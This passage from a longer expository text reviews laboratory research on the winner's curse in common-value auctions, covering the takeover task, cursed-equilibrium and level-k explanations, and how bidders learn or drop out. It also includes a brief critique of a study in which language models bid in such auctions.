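Bidders may also overbid because they enjoy beating other people. The takeover task cannot test this because it has no rival bidder. Van den Bos, Li and colleagues (2008), in *The value of victory*, found that people bid close to the rational prediction against computers but overbid against humans, even when the experimenters had removed the difficulty of working out the correct bid. If people overbid only because they miscalculated, the kind of opponent should not have mattered.

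The two findings are compatible, since limits on reasoning can explain why people overbid or underbid depending on the design of the task, and rivalry can explain why some of them keep overbidding when they know the right bid. People seem to weigh rivalry against money. In Migheli's *The Winner's Curse in Auctions with Losses*, where the second-highest bidder also lost money, how much people were willing to pay to win depended on how much they stood to lose.

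### Language models in the same auctions

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had five language models bid in laboratory auctions, each against copies of itself. The best-documented results are for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In first-price common-value auctions, its winners lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven, and the share of winners who made a profit fell from 24 per cent to zero. The students also did worse in larger groups.

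Shah and colleagues' comparison of these losses with human losses is less direct than it appears. They cite human losses of $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven, which they attribute to Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment. But winners in that experiment's small groups made a profit of $4.32. The two loss figures match those Kagel and Levin report for a later experiment, in which inexperienced bidders competed against an insider who knew the item's true value.

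Shah and colleagues describe a common-value setting in which the item is worth between $20 and $29 and each signal can be off by up to $20 in either direction. If the GPT-4o auctions used those amounts, the average winning bid with seven bidders was about $30, which is more than the item could be worth. Students in Kagel and Levin's laboratory could hardly have missed this, because the experimenters calculated the maximum possible value for them. Some of GPT-4o's losses probably came from ignoring the stated range rather than from failing to consider what winning implies about the item's value.

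GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, gives a better idea of how hard common-value auctions are. When each bidder knew what the item was worth to him, its sealed bids were within 1.4 per cent of the theoretical benchmark on average. When the value was common, and bidders had to consider what winning would imply about it, the model's deviation in first-price auctions was 30 per cent. The deviation was 60 per cent for GPT-4o and about 48 per cent for the human benchmark that Shah and colleagues reconstructed from published results. But the 30 per cent figure comes from 30 auctions, and none of the five models tested dates from 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

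### From the laboratory to real sales

Experimenters know every bidder's signal and the true value, unlike researchers studying the lease records, so they can identify an excessive bid even when it makes money. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the number of rivals or the information available. By doing this, they found that bidders' responses were wrong in direction as well as size.

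These experiments do not show that oil companies overbid. Companies have more money at stake, employ specialists and can take months over a decision. But no company sees its rivals' estimates and the true value within minutes of bidding, so Kagel and Levin expect learning to be slower outside the laboratory. Staff may also move to other jobs before anyone knows whether their bids were profitable.

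A firm can undo its own correction for the winner's curse. A geologist at a major oil company told Kagel that when its bidding department began to bid further below the geologists' estimates and won very few tracts, the geologists raised their estimates because they wanted to drill. Students in laboratory auctions have no colleagues who gain from inflating their estimates.

The size of the error also depends on how the experimenters describe the uncertainty. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares ordinary common-value auctions with strategically equivalent ones in which bidders are uncertain about a probability rather than a value. Subjects overbid substantially in the common-value auctions, but their bids in the common-probability auctions were consistent with equilibrium. The difference came from how they estimated the item's value, not from how they bid once they had an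 estimate.

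## Experiments that isolate the cause of overbidding

Neither limited liability nor the pleasure of winning accounts for most of the overbidding in student auctions, so the remaining explanation is a mistake in reasoning. A bidder has to guess how his rivals will bid, realize that winning would suggest his own estimate is too high, and work out by how much. He could go wrong at any of these steps, and experimenters can't tell which from the bids alone, so they have built simpler tasks that leave out some of the steps.

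### The takeover task

The best known of these experiments is the takeover task. Samuelson and Bazerman, who also ran the coin jar auctions, described it in 1985, and Holt and Sherman later adapted it to test whether the thrill of winning causes overbidding. In the original, a buyer makes one offer for a firm without knowing its value. The firm is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every amount equally likely, and 50 per cent more to the buyer.

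A buyer who offers 60 gets the firm only if it is worth 60 or less to its owner. Such firms are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to the buyer, so he loses 15 on average per purchase. For any offer B, the firms he gets are worth B/2 on average to their owners and 3B/4 to him, so he loses B/4 on average per purchase.

A higher offer makes purchases more frequent and the average loss larger, so the best offer is zero. This is surprising because every firm is worth more to the buyer than to its owner, so both would gain from a sale at the right price. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof had analysed a similar problem in markets where the seller knows whether he is selling a defective product, or "lemon", and the buyer does not.

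Most people offer between 50 and 75, although a buyer who offers 65 loses about 16 per purchase on average. He makes money only when the firm is worth between 43 and 65 to its owner, which is true of a third of the firms he can buy at that price. The typical explanation for these offers, given in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009), is that buyers reason that the firm is worth 50 on average to its owner and therefore 75 to them, so an offer of about 65 should leave both sides with a good profit.

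A buyer whose offer is accepted should infer that the firm is worth no more to its owner than the amount offered. As in the auctions, a naive buyer relies on an average value that includes cases in which the owner would have rejected the offer.

### Two theories of mistaken beliefs

Two influential theories attribute the winner's curse to bidders' false beliefs about other people. In both, each bidder still makes the best bid he can given those beliefs.

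In Eyster and Rabin's (2005) theory of cursed equilibrium, a cursed bidder knows how often other people will take each action but overlooks how their actions depend on what they know. In a common-value auction, he correctly predicts how often his rivals will bid low. But he does not connect their low bids with low signals, so his estimate of the item's value stays the same when he supposes that he has outbid them.

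In the takeover task, a fully cursed buyer knows that an offer of B succeeds B per cent of the time, but he thinks the chance is the same whatever the firm is worth. He therefore values any firm he might buy at 75 and expects to earn 75 − B per purchase. His expected profit per offer is (75 − B) × B/100, which is highest when B is 37.5. At that offer, he expects to gain 37.5 per purchase but loses about 9.4 on average.

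The theory also allows for partial cursedness, on a scale from 0 (fully rational) to 1 (fully cursed). A buyer at 0.5 would offer 30. No buyer on the scale would offer more than 37.5, so cursed equilibrium cannot explain offers of 50 to 75, though its predictions are closer to them than the fully rational prediction is.

Crawford and Iriberri (2007) applied a different theory to auctions, level-k thinking, which classifies people by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. If level-0 bidders bid at random, beating them reveals nothing about the item, so a level-1 bidder in a second-price auction would bid his signal, which is the naive bid.

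The prediction depends heavily on how level-0 players behave. If they bid their signals instead, a level-1 bidder in the earlier second-price example would shade more than in equilibrium. If a level-0 owner in the takeover task accepted or refused offers at random, a higher offer would be no more likely to succeed, so a level-1 buyer would offer zero. Charness and Levin consider this the most natural way to apply the theory to the task, and it fails to predict the overbidding.

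Level-k describes how people play an unfamiliar game for the first time, whereas cursed equilibrium describes how they play after they have learned as much as their limited understanding allows.

### Cards in place of a seller

Charness and Levin reasoned that if mistaken beliefs about other people cause the curse, it should vanish when there are no other people. They replaced the owner with a screen of 100 cards, numbered 0 to 99. Each student saw all the cards, then the computer shuffled them and turned them face down, and the student named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's number, the student paid the bid and received one and a half times the number. Otherwise nothing happened. The instructions did not mention a seller. The 388 students, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each played 60 rounds, six of which counted for payment at ten cents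 a unit.

The students still overbid. Their average bid was between 29 and 39 in different versions of the 100-card task, although the best bid was zero. Students who started with this task and had the shorter of two sets of instructions bid zero only 8 per cent of the time. These averages are lower than the usual 50 to 75, but Charness and Levin didn't run a version with a human seller for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from removing the seller. The averages are close to 37.5, the cursed-equilibrium bid, even though the students had nobody whose behaviour they could misjudge.

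When the best bid is zero, a student who understands the task perfectly may get bored and bid something anyway. Charness and Levin therefore ran another version with cards numbered 20 to 119, where the best bid is 40 and earns 5 per purchase. Bids averaged 63 with the shorter instructions and 68 with the fuller ones, and at least 83 per cent of them were too high. That percentage is weak evidence against random bidding, because Charness and Levin calculate that about 80 per cent of random bids would also have been above 40. Better evidence is that the most common bids were between 60 and 79. A student who ignored the selection effect would make bids like these, since the average card was worth about 104 to him and a bid in that range seems to leave a comfortable profit.

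### Only two possible values

The 100-card task requires some difficult arithmetic, so Charness and Levin cut the possible values to two. In one version, half the cards were worth 0 and half 99. In the other, half were worth 20 and half 119.

When the cards are worth either 20 or 119, the only bids that make sense are 20 and 119. A bid of 70, for example, wins the same cards as a bid of 20 but costs 50 more.

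| Bid | Card is 20 | Card is 119 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Pays 20, receives 30, gains 10 | No purchase | +5.00 |
| 119 | Pays 119, receives 30, loses 89 | Pays 119, receives 178.50, gains 59.50 | −14.75 |

Most students saw that bids between the two values were pointless. In the version with values of 0 and 99, 83 per cent of bids with the shorter instructions and 91 per cent with the fuller ones were at one of the two values (or at 100, in case a tie did not count as a win). But many students chose the higher value. The best bid was zero, and between 30 and 59 per cent of bids were at that amount, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks. With values of 20 and 119, students chose 20 about half the time.

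Both belief theories predict bids poorly here, even if one treats the computer as a seller. A fully cursed buyer facing cards of 0 and 99 values every card at 74.25. He would bid zero, because he expects that bid to win half the time and 99 is more than he thinks the card is worth. A level-1 buyer would also bid zero.

A student who bids 99 is making a different mistake from one who offers 65 for a firm. A bid of 99 wins every card, so there is no selection effect, and the student learns nothing about a card's value from winning it. He loses 24.75 on average because he pays more than an average card is worth. Someone who ignored the selection effect but did the arithmetic correctly would have avoided this loss. Charness and Levin attribute both mistakes to difficulty with contingent reasoning, which means working out what would be true if some future event happened. This explanation fits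 the bid of 99, because the student has not worked out what it would bring with each card. Poor contingent reasoning, in this sense, includes more than failing to allow for what winning implies.

Many students lost more money in the simpler two-value version than in the 100-card version. According to Charness and Levin, a naive bidder who always bid 68 in the 100-card version would lose 11.56 per round, less than half as much as someone who always bid 99 in the two-value version.

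### The same choice as a lottery

Students who bid 99 may have liked the gamble. To test this, Charness and Levin described the outcomes of four bids to 86 other students without mentioning bids or cards. For the version with values of 0 and 99, the choices were nothing for certain, an even chance of losing $3.30, an even chance of losing $6.60, or even chances of losing $9.90 and gaining $4.95. Each student chose once.

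| Card values | Best bid | Chose it, shorter instructions | Chose it, fuller instructions | Chose the equivalent lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 99 | 0 | 30–49% | 38–59% | 85% |
| 20 or 119 | 20 | 49% | 58% | 75% |

About 80 per cent of the students in the lottery experiment made the best choice, so most people don't want this gamble when they can see what it is. Fuller instructions, which took students through examples of bids and cards, also helped in the two-value tasks, as one would expect if students had trouble working out the consequences of a bid. Students who did better on four questions about probability made the best bid more often, so difficulty with probability seems to have added to the problem.

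The lotteries are less conclusive about how much of the overbidding comes from poor contingent reasoning. With values of 20 and 119, the gap between the fuller instructions and the lotteries was only 17 percentage points, and only 40 students chose among those lotteries. These students also chose once from four options, whereas those given the fuller instructions could name any bid in each of 30 rounds, and some may have bid high for variety. Moser (2017), in *Hypothetical thinking and the winner's curse*, objects that turning the task into lotteries changes its whole structure, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to any one change.

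Eyster and Rabin replied that one can read their theory less literally, as describing people who don't look for the connection between an offer's success and the firm's value, whether or not anyone is selling. Crawford and Iriberri also argued that something like level-k thinking might describe how people first approach a problem they face alone, if it is difficult in the same way as predicting an opponent. These readings make the theories compatible with overbidding on the 100 cards, but they don't explain why students bid 99 when there were only two values, because both theories predict a bid of zero.

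### Do the results apply to auctions?

The takeover task is not an auction, and people might reason differently when bidding for cards than when trying to beat rivals. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) raised this objection to Charness and Levin's experiment and ran an auction known as the maximal game. The item is worth the higher of the two bidders' signals, and the winner pays the loser's bid.

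A bidder in this game should bid his own signal. If he bids more and wins at a price above his signal, his rival must have bid that price. As long as the rival bid no less than his own signal, the price is at least as high as both signals, so the item cannot be worth more than the winner pays.

Subjects in an experiment by Ivanov, Levin and Niederle bid more than their signals. Each subject then bid against a computer that copied their own earlier bids, so they no longer had to guess how their opponent would behave. Overbidding should have fallen if false beliefs had caused it, but it did not. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle concluded that belief-based theories could not explain the winner's curse.

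Other economists disputed this conclusion. Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015) argued that belief theories could account for some of the results. They also objected that bidding against a known computer program is a decision problem for one person, so concepts from game theory do not apply to it in the way that Ivanov, Levin and Niederle assumed. Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey combined the belief theories with a model of imprecise choice, in which people don't always make the best bid given their beliefs, and this fitted the same data very well. But they also found that the belief theories predict behaviour in these games very badly without the added imprecision. The combined model therefore attributes much of the behaviour to errors that the bidders' beliefs do not explain.

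### Removing beliefs and inference separately

Koch and Penczynski (2017), in *The Winner's Curse: Conditional Reasoning and Belief Formation*, measured both difficulties in the same experiment. Their 182 subjects at the University of Mannheim played a common-value auction with two bidders. One bidder's signal was 3 above the true value and the other's was 3 below, and neither knew which signal he had. A bidder with a signal of 125 knew that the item was worth either 122 or 128. If both bid the same amount below their signals, the one with the higher signal wins, so a winner with a signal of 125 gets an item worth 122. Bidders could bid up to 8 above or below their signals, and the equilibrium bid was 8 below, or 117 for a signal of 125.

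In a second version, Koch and Penczynski removed the need to infer anything from winning by stating in the rules what a win implied about the item's value. They told both bidders the two possible values, 122 and 128, and gave them no private signals. A bidder who bid at least 6 more than the other won an item that was equally likely to have either value. If the bids were closer than that, chance decided the winner and the item was worth 122. The best replies were the same as in the auction.

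Independently of this change, Koch and Penczynski removed the need to guess how the opponent would bid. In some rounds, subjects played against a computer that they knew would bid its signal, or the midpoint of the two values in the version without signals. The table gives the percentage of subjects in each situation whose average bid was close to the best reply, or at least sensible given some reasonable belief about the opponent.

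| | Human opponent | Computer with a known rule |
|---|---|---|
| Auction (must infer from winning) | 12% | 43% |
| Same game with the inference spelled out | 39% | 64% |

Both changes helped by similar amounts. Koch and Penczynski also measured bids on a scale where 0 is the best bid and 1 is the average of random bidding. Subjects scored 0.29 in the easiest situation. Having to infer something from winning added 0.18, and having to guess the opponent's bids added 0.20. Having to do both added 0.52, more than the sum of the two. This may explain why the winner's curse is so common in auctions and why belief theories do better in games that don't require contingent reasoning.

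People who bid lower against computers may simply be less keen to beat them, as van den Bos and colleagues' results suggest. Koch and Penczynski partly address this by comparing bids against people in both cases, so that rivalry with a human opponent was always present. Of the subjects who had first played the auction against the computer, without learning the results, 39 per cent made sensible bids against people, compared with 12 per cent of those who started against people. The groups' average bids did not differ significantly, though, so the evidence is mixed.

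In a further experiment, Koch and Penczynski had subjects in teams of two discuss their bids in writing. Only 15 per cent of the subjects considered what the other team would do. Many bidders may therefore form no beliefs about their rivals, which neither cursed equilibrium nor level-k thinking describes well.

### Making the event of winning visible

An auction's format can also help bidders think about what winning implies. Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015), in *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning*, compared three formats. The first was the Dutch auction, in which the price falls from a high start until someone stops the clock and buys at that price. A bidder about to stop the clock knows that nobody else has stopped it yet, which strongly suggests that the others have lower signals. In a "silent" version, the clock kept running until every bidder had stopped it, and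 nobody learned who had stopped it first until the end. The third format was the ordinary first-price sealed-bid auction.

The sealed-bid, silent-clock and ordinary-clock auctions are strategically equivalent, so cursed equilibrium and level-k thinking each predict the same bids in all three. With six bidders, winners lost an average of 5.74 in the sealed-bid auction, 7.04 with the silent clock and 2.38 with the ordinary clock. One of the ordinary-clock sessions used a smaller error range, 12 instead of 24, which would have reduced its losses. But bidders also shaded their bids by a significantly larger fraction of the error range with the ordinary clock, a measure that adjusts for this difference. In private-value auctions, where winning gives no information about the item's worth, the format made no difference. The ordinary clock therefore seems to have helped bidders see what winning implied.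 They still lost money with it, although equilibrium bidding would have earned them nearly 7 per auction with the larger error range.

Levin and colleagues also tested reasoning directly with cards. One deck had two cards, one black on both sides and one with a black side and a white side. They drew a card at random and placed it with a random side up. If the visible side is black, the chance that the hidden side is also black is two-thirds, because two of the three black sides belong to the all-black card. Most subjects put the chance at one-half.

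Subjects also had to say how much an expert who wanted to guess the hidden colour should pay to see the visible side first. The answer is nothing, because black is the better guess whichever colour is showing. If the visible side is white, the card must be the mixed one, so its hidden side is black. To answer correctly, the subject has to consider both colours and notice that neither would change the guess. Subjects who did better on either kind of question shaded more in the sealed-bid and silent-clock common-value auctions, even after controlling for university admission test scores. In the private-value auctions, errors on the card questions had no effect on shading. Overbidding therefore seems to come partly from failing to think through the possible cases and partly from getting the probabilities wrong.

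Moser's experiment is a more direct test of cursed equilibrium. He paired 72 participants in a version of Avery and Kagel's auction, in which the item is worth the sum of the two bidders' signals. Each signal was between 0 and 10 or between 50 and 60. With a signal of 5, the naive bid is 35 and the equilibrium bid is 10. With a signal of 55, the naive bid is 85 and the equilibrium bid is 110.

After bidding in 15 auctions without learning the results, the participants faced the same auctions again, against their opponents' earlier bids. Moser told some of them whether each of their first bids had been higher or lower than the opponent's. A cursed bidder has no reason to respond to this information, because he sees no connection between the opponent's bid and the opponent's signal. But participants who learned that they had won with a low signal lowered their bids 79 per cent of the time,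 compared with 42 per cent for those who had won with a high signal. In the low-signal cases, 73 per cent of the lowered bids were no higher than 20, which is the most the item can be worth when both signals are low. Many of these participants had apparently worked out that the opponent's signal must also be low.

The information did not always help. People who learned that they had lost usually raised their bids regardless of their signal, and low-signal losers moved further from the equilibrium bid. Moser thinks they may have been disappointed at losing. His participants could often draw the right conclusion when an event had a clear implication, but they also relied on simple rules that sometimes misled them.

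In all these tasks, the bidder considers events that may or may not happen. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), using a version of the takeover task without a human seller, attribute much of the failure to this uncertainty. The two-value task suggests why it might matter. If a student had to buy both a card worth 20 and a card worth 119, bidding 119 for each, he could add up the results and see that he would lose 29.50 for certain. When he will get only one of the cards, he may think about the good one and give too little weight to the other.

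### When the odds are uncertain instead of the prize

Poor contingent reasoning is not the whole explanation, because auctions that require the same reasoning can produce different bids, as the common-probability auctions mentioned earlier show. In *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle*, Ngangoué and Schotter studied these auctions in four experiments with 360 students at New York University. Four students bid for a lottery ticket, and the winner paid his bid and received the ticket's payout. Bidders knew either the chance of a prize or its size, but not both.

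Suppose a ticket has a 60 per cent chance of paying a prize of unknown size, and a bidder's signal is that the prize is about 50 credits. Based on his signal alone, the ticket is worth 30 credits on average. If the prize is instead 60 credits and his signal is that the chance of winning it is about 50 per cent, the ticket is again worth 30. The selection effect and the equilibrium bid are the same in both auctions.

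When the size of the prize was uncertain, the median bid was 13.6 credits above the naive bid, and winners lost an average of 24 credits (six credits were worth a dollar). When the probability was uncertain, the median bid was 3.8 credits below the naive bid and close to equilibrium, but winners still lost an average of 10 credits because they had bid more than the others.

These figures leave out people who often bid more than the ticket could pay. They made up 3 of the 55 students in the first group and 13 of the 52 in the second, so the probability auctions may have confused more people. Ngangoué and Schotter report that a substantial difference between the auctions remains when they include everyone.

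In Ngangoué and Schotter's other experiments, students who priced the same tickets without rivals came close to the average payout, whether the prizes or the probabilities were uncertain. Students who had just taken part in 40 auctions greatly overestimated the tickets with uncertain prizes but not those with uncertain probabilities. When asked to estimate a ticket's worth assuming they held the highest signal, these experienced bidders gave about the same answer as before, so they had not allowed for the selection effect in either kind of auction.

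Better contingent reasoning therefore does not explain the good bids in the probability auctions. Ngangoué and Schotter suggest that bidders facing an uncertain prize may dwell on its largest possible value because they hope to win, whereas bidders facing an uncertain probability have to multiply it by the prize to reach a bid and so think in averages. They have not tested either idea conclusively. Students who forget to multiply the prize by its chance would also overbid in the auctions with an uncertain prize. Ordinary common-value auctions don't require that step, so the result may not carry over to them.

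In the last experiment, the students learned that their signal was the highest and what the ticket was worth on average given that fact. Bids for tickets with uncertain prizes fell but were still too high on average. The students correctly expected their rivals to overbid. It is hard to explain as a failure of contingent reasoning why bidders who knew what the ticket was worth would still pay too much to beat those rivals, when losing would have cost them nothing.

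Both Koch and Penczynski and Moser withheld results during their main experiments to study how people reason before they have learned from losses. Koch and Penczynski point out that bidders can learn from losses to bid less without understanding why. People's bids in a first encounter are therefore weak evidence of how much they would lose after a hundred rounds, or of whether those who had stopped losing would do any better in an unfamiliar auction.

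## What repetition and feedback teach bidders

When Kagel and Levin first ran auctions for real money, they expected the winner's curse to disappear once people had seen a few results. They later wrote that this forecast "could not have been more wrong", because beginners kept overbidding. People who came back for another session did better and made money when bidding in small groups, which suggests that they had learned from experience.

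But winners' profits can also rise without anyone learning. Bankruptcies shrink the group, and shading that loses money among six bidders can be profitable among four. Kagel and Levin acknowledge that their first experiment lacked a proper safeguard against this, so later ones used spare bidders. Spare bidders don't stop the worst bidders from leaving, though. Someone who has lost his starting money may ignore the invitation to return, so a larger share of the second session may be people who bid sensibly from the start.

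### Learning or leaving

Garvin and Kagel (1994), in *Learning in Common Value Auctions*, recruited large numbers of beginners and invited all of them back. Kagel and Levin report that the most aggressive bidders and those who had gone bankrupt declined to return more often than the others. The bidders who remained also learned to bid less. The dropout pattern was strong in the data, but the experimenters hardly noticed it while running the sessions.

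Casari and colleagues tried to measure how much each process contributes. They recruited 251 students at Ohio State University for two sessions a week apart, with up to 30 auctions in the first and 36 in the second. Students bid in groups of six, ε was $15, and everyone saw the usual results after each auction. The experimenters varied how much money students had to lose and how much they would gain by returning for the second session.

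Students in the control group received the usual $10 starting balance and $5 fee for turning up each week. In the other two groups, half the students started with $10 and half with $15, and every active bidder had a 50% chance of receiving 50 cents after each auction, regardless of his bid. The "bonus" group received a $20 fee and half of the first week's earnings only after completing the second week. According to Casari and colleagues' 2005 staff report, the experimenters explained this condition after the students had registered, and nobody withdrew. The "random" group collected its first-week money at once, and the experimenters then randomly offered each student either $5 or $15 to return.

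These incentives raised the return rate from 60 per cent in the control group to 74 per cent in the random group and 96 per cent in the bonus group. The difference was largest among bankrupt students. In the control group, 48 per cent of them returned, compared with about 71 per cent of solvent students. In the bonus group, 88 per cent of bankrupt students returned.

Across all groups, winners lost an average of $2.47 per auction in the first week and earned an average of 75 cents in the second. Equilibrium bidding would have earned them about $4.25 per auction in both weeks. The share of winning bids above the break-even bid fell from 66 to 33 per cent, and the share of students who went bankrupt fell from 37 to 13 per cent. The bidder with the highest signal won 60 per cent of auctions in the first week and 80 per cent in the second, which suggests that bidders had begun to shade their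 bids by more similar amounts.

Losers leaving cannot explain most of this gain in profit. In the bonus group, 72 of the 75 students returned, and winners' average profit still rose by $3.39, from a loss of $2.91 to a gain of 48 cents. It rose by $3.63 in the control group, where two in five students did not return. The difference between the two increases is well within what chance could produce.

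Casari and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most of the improvement between the weeks came from selection, meaning the loss of the weaker bidders. The two results are compatible because this conclusion covers only the change from the last auction of the first week to the first auction of the second. In samples with the usual bankruptcies and absences, women's shading appeared to rise over that interval by $5.06 among business and economics majors and by $3.35 among "other" majors, meaning those outside business, economics, science and engineering. In samples with few bankruptcies and nearly full attendance, the increases were $1.91 and $1.29. Selection therefore accounted for a little over 60 per cent of the women's apparent improvement between sessions. Casari and colleagues put the share for men at 75 per cent or more.

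These percentages are rough because the shading estimates behind them have standard errors of up to about a dollar, and the first-week and second-week samples did not consist of the same people. Men's shading in the fuller samples fell slightly between the weeks, so the safest reading is that men learned little or nothing from a week's reflection.

Within the first session, bankruptcies bias the results in the opposite direction, because they remove the people with the most to learn. Among students who started with $15 and also had the lottery, 20 per cent went bankrupt, compared with 42 to 46 per cent of the others. Over 30 auctions, women in the better-funded group increased their shading by $6.50, while the other women increased theirs by only $2.08. Men's shading rose by $1.57 in the better-funded group and 20 cents among the rest. The extra $5 covered about two average losses. It hardly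 changed how students bid at first (those with $15 bid 53 cents lower than those with $10), so it mainly kept them in the auction long enough to learn. Earlier experiments therefore probably understated how much people learn during a session and overstated how much they learn between sessions.

These estimates cannot show how quickly the learning happened. The equation Casari and colleagues fitted assumes that learning slows with practice, so every learner who follows it completes 89 per cent of the 30-auction change by the tenth auction. Lind and Plott provide separate evidence that early rounds matter most, as their buyers made nearly all their losses in the first ten auctions.

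### Who kept losing

The next table shows how much students with test scores between the national median and the top 5 per cent shaded their bids on average. It uses the samples that bankruptcies and absences distorted least. Break-even shading was $10.71.

| | Week 1, first auction | Week 1, auction 30 | Week 2, first auction | Week 2, auction 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, other majors | $3.92 | $10.42 | $11.71 | $12.72 |
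| Women, business or economics | $1.03 | $7.54 | $9.45 | $10.46 |
| Men, other majors | $11.20 | $12.76 | $11.86 | $12.19 |
| Men, business or economics | $8.31 | $9.88 | $9.60 | $9.93 |

Women initially shaded their bids about $7 less than men did, but closed the gap by the second week. Casari and colleagues had not expected this gap, and it remained after they controlled for test scores and majors. Women's greater average aversion to risk cannot explain bids above the break-even level. Casari and colleagues suggest that the women had less experience of competitive situations, but they did not test this. Large early losses may have pushed women to adjust faster, though it is then unclear why business and economics students, who also started badly, did not do the same.

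Business and economics students shaded their bids significantly less than other students in both weeks. Their final shading was within one standard error of the break-even amount, so the evidence that they bid worse than other students is stronger than the evidence that they were still losing money. If their courses had made them aggressive, first-year students, who had taken few such courses, should have bid differently from older ones. Casari and colleagues found no significant difference and concluded that people who choose these subjects are already more aggressive in commercial settings.

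Absences could easily have hidden this. Among students with the ordinary incentives to return, business and economics majors appeared to shade their bids by about a dollar more than other students in the second week. The weakest of them had not returned, and a researcher who saw only those who did might have concluded that business students learn especially well.

Students with below-median scores on the SAT or ACT, the American college admission tests, were more likely to go bankrupt, and on average they were still bidding above the break-even level at the end of the second week. There were only about 22 of them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Students in the top 5 per cent did only slightly better than those in the middle. A fifth of the whole sample had scores in the national top 5 per cent, compared with a twentieth of the university's students, so a more typical group would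 probably have lost more.

Knowing about the winner's curse does not guarantee that a bidder will avoid it. Casari and colleagues recall an MBA student who arrived at an early session, asked, "Is this the winner's curse experiment?" and was bankrupt by the fifth auction.

Standard statistical corrections for dropouts missed the bias in these data, which researchers could detect only by using the random variation in starting money and return payments. Researchers who study real companies rarely have such variation, so if the firms in an industry bid better after 20 years, researchers may not be able to tell whether those firms improved or the reckless ones disappeared.

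Whether bidders learn or are eliminated matters in practice, because elimination is an expensive way to improve an industry's bidding. In 1996, the United States sold a block of radio spectrum reserved for small businesses, and most of it went unused for years because winners could not pay what they had bid. Casari and colleagues see this as some justification for lists of qualified bidders, which the European Union adopted for public contracts. Under such rules, a firm typically has to prove itself on small projects before it may bid for large ones, so it makes its first mistakes on projects too small to ruin it.

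### Learning from other people's losses

In a group of six, a bidder wins about five of every 30 auctions and sees other people's results in the other 25 or so, so he ignores most of the evidence if he learns only from the money he loses himself.

Garvin and Kagel found that bidders learn both from their own results and from observing other bidders' results. Suppose an item is worth $500, and the winner had a signal of $511, bid $10 below it, and lost $1. A losing bidder who usually bids $5 below his signal can see from the posted results that he would have bid $506 with the winner's signal and lost $6. Kagel and Levin report that bidders responded to such hypothetical losses as well as to actual ones.

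Casari and colleagues' analysis of bankruptcies fits this account. Students who had often held the highest signal in earlier auctions, and had therefore been most exposed to losses, were less likely to go bankrupt later. The risk also fell the longer a student had been bidding. But as Casari and colleagues pointed out in the staff report, students who survived several high signals may never have overbid.

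Armantier (2004), in *Does Observation Influence Learning?*, tested the effect of observation by restricting what bidders saw after each auction. Bidders who could see their opponents' bids and earnings came to bid more alike and moved towards equilibrium faster. Armantier estimated that learning from other people's results was about as important as learning from one's own.

Bidders also have to feel their losses to learn from them. Cox, Dinkin and Swarthout (2001) reset students' balances before every auction so that nobody could go bankrupt, as in the 1998 test of limited liability, and paid them for three of the 30 auctions, chosen at random at the end. Casari and colleagues report that this made overbidding significantly worse than in otherwise identical auctions that paid out every time. They suggest that students give less attention to a loss that may never count than to one that has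 just happened. Because resetting balances and paying at random prevents bankruptcies but also weakens learning, Casari and colleagues instead gave their students larger starting balances and let the losses stand.

Kagel and Levin added a bidder who knew the item's true value, thinking that competing against this insider might shock the others into caution and speed up their learning. But beginners did not overcome the winner's curse any faster.

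### Where improvement stops

With enough practice, most bidders make a profit, but a small one. Kagel and Richard found that bidders they call super-experienced had learned to avoid the winner's curse but still earned less than half of the equilibrium profit.

The bidders in Kagel and Richard's study used rules of thumb made up of straight-line pieces (for example, one fixed reduction over most of the range of signals and a different rule near the ends). Kagel and Richard show that such rules could in principle support an equilibrium in which bidders earn at least as much as they would with the more complicated theoretical formula. Difficulty with the mathematics therefore cannot by itself explain the missing profit. The bidders were also far from using the best rule of this type against the rivals they faced.

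Part of the explanation may be that the last step pays so little. Suppose six people all shade by $12 when ε = $15. Each wins one auction in six and earns $1.29 on average when he does, or about 21 cents per auction. If one of them starts shading by $15, as he should, he will earn about 34 cents per auction but win only one auction in 11. The extra 13 cents adds up to less than $5 over a session of 36 auctions. He would also find the improvement hard to notice, because his earnings from a single auction have a standard deviation of about $1.50. He might need hundreds of auctions to tell from results alone which rule was better.

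Losses return when experienced bidders face many rivals. Cox, Dinkin and Swarthout let people choose between bidding and earning money from another activity, so anyone losing money in the auctions had a better option. EconPort's *Winner's Curse in First-Price Auctions*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, reports that the curse was not a serious problem with three to eight experienced bidders. With 12 experienced potential bidders it was still significant, even though they were free not to bid.

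The same pattern appeared in Kagel and Levin's auctions, where people who made money against three rivals lost it against six. Kagel and Levin conclude that bidders learn what works in a specific situation and do not acquire a theory they can apply elsewhere. A bidder who has found by trial and error how far to shade his bid in a group of four does not know why that amount works, so he has no reason to expect it to fail in a group of seven.

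*Cross-Game Learning* (Kagel, 1995) tested whether bidders' experience carries over when the auction rules change. People who had practised in first-price sealed-bid auctions did better in ascending auctions, but practice in ascending auctions gave no advantage in first-price ones. Kagel and Levin attribute the difference to what each group had learned. Cautious bidding helps in both auctions, but bidders in ascending auctions also learn to rely on the prices at which others drop out, and a sealed-bid auction has no such prices.

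Experienced bidders can produce the prices theory predicts without reasoning the way the theory assumes. Ascending auctions brought the seller less money than first-price auctions when the bidders were beginners, but after enough practice they brought more, as theory predicts. Kagel and Levin found, however, that a simple rule of averaging signals described these bids better than the equilibrium formula did. A bidder can follow that rule without realizing that winning implies anything about his estimate. The rule and the formula gave almost the same prices because of the way the experimenters had drawn the signals, so a different distribution could have made the prices differ.

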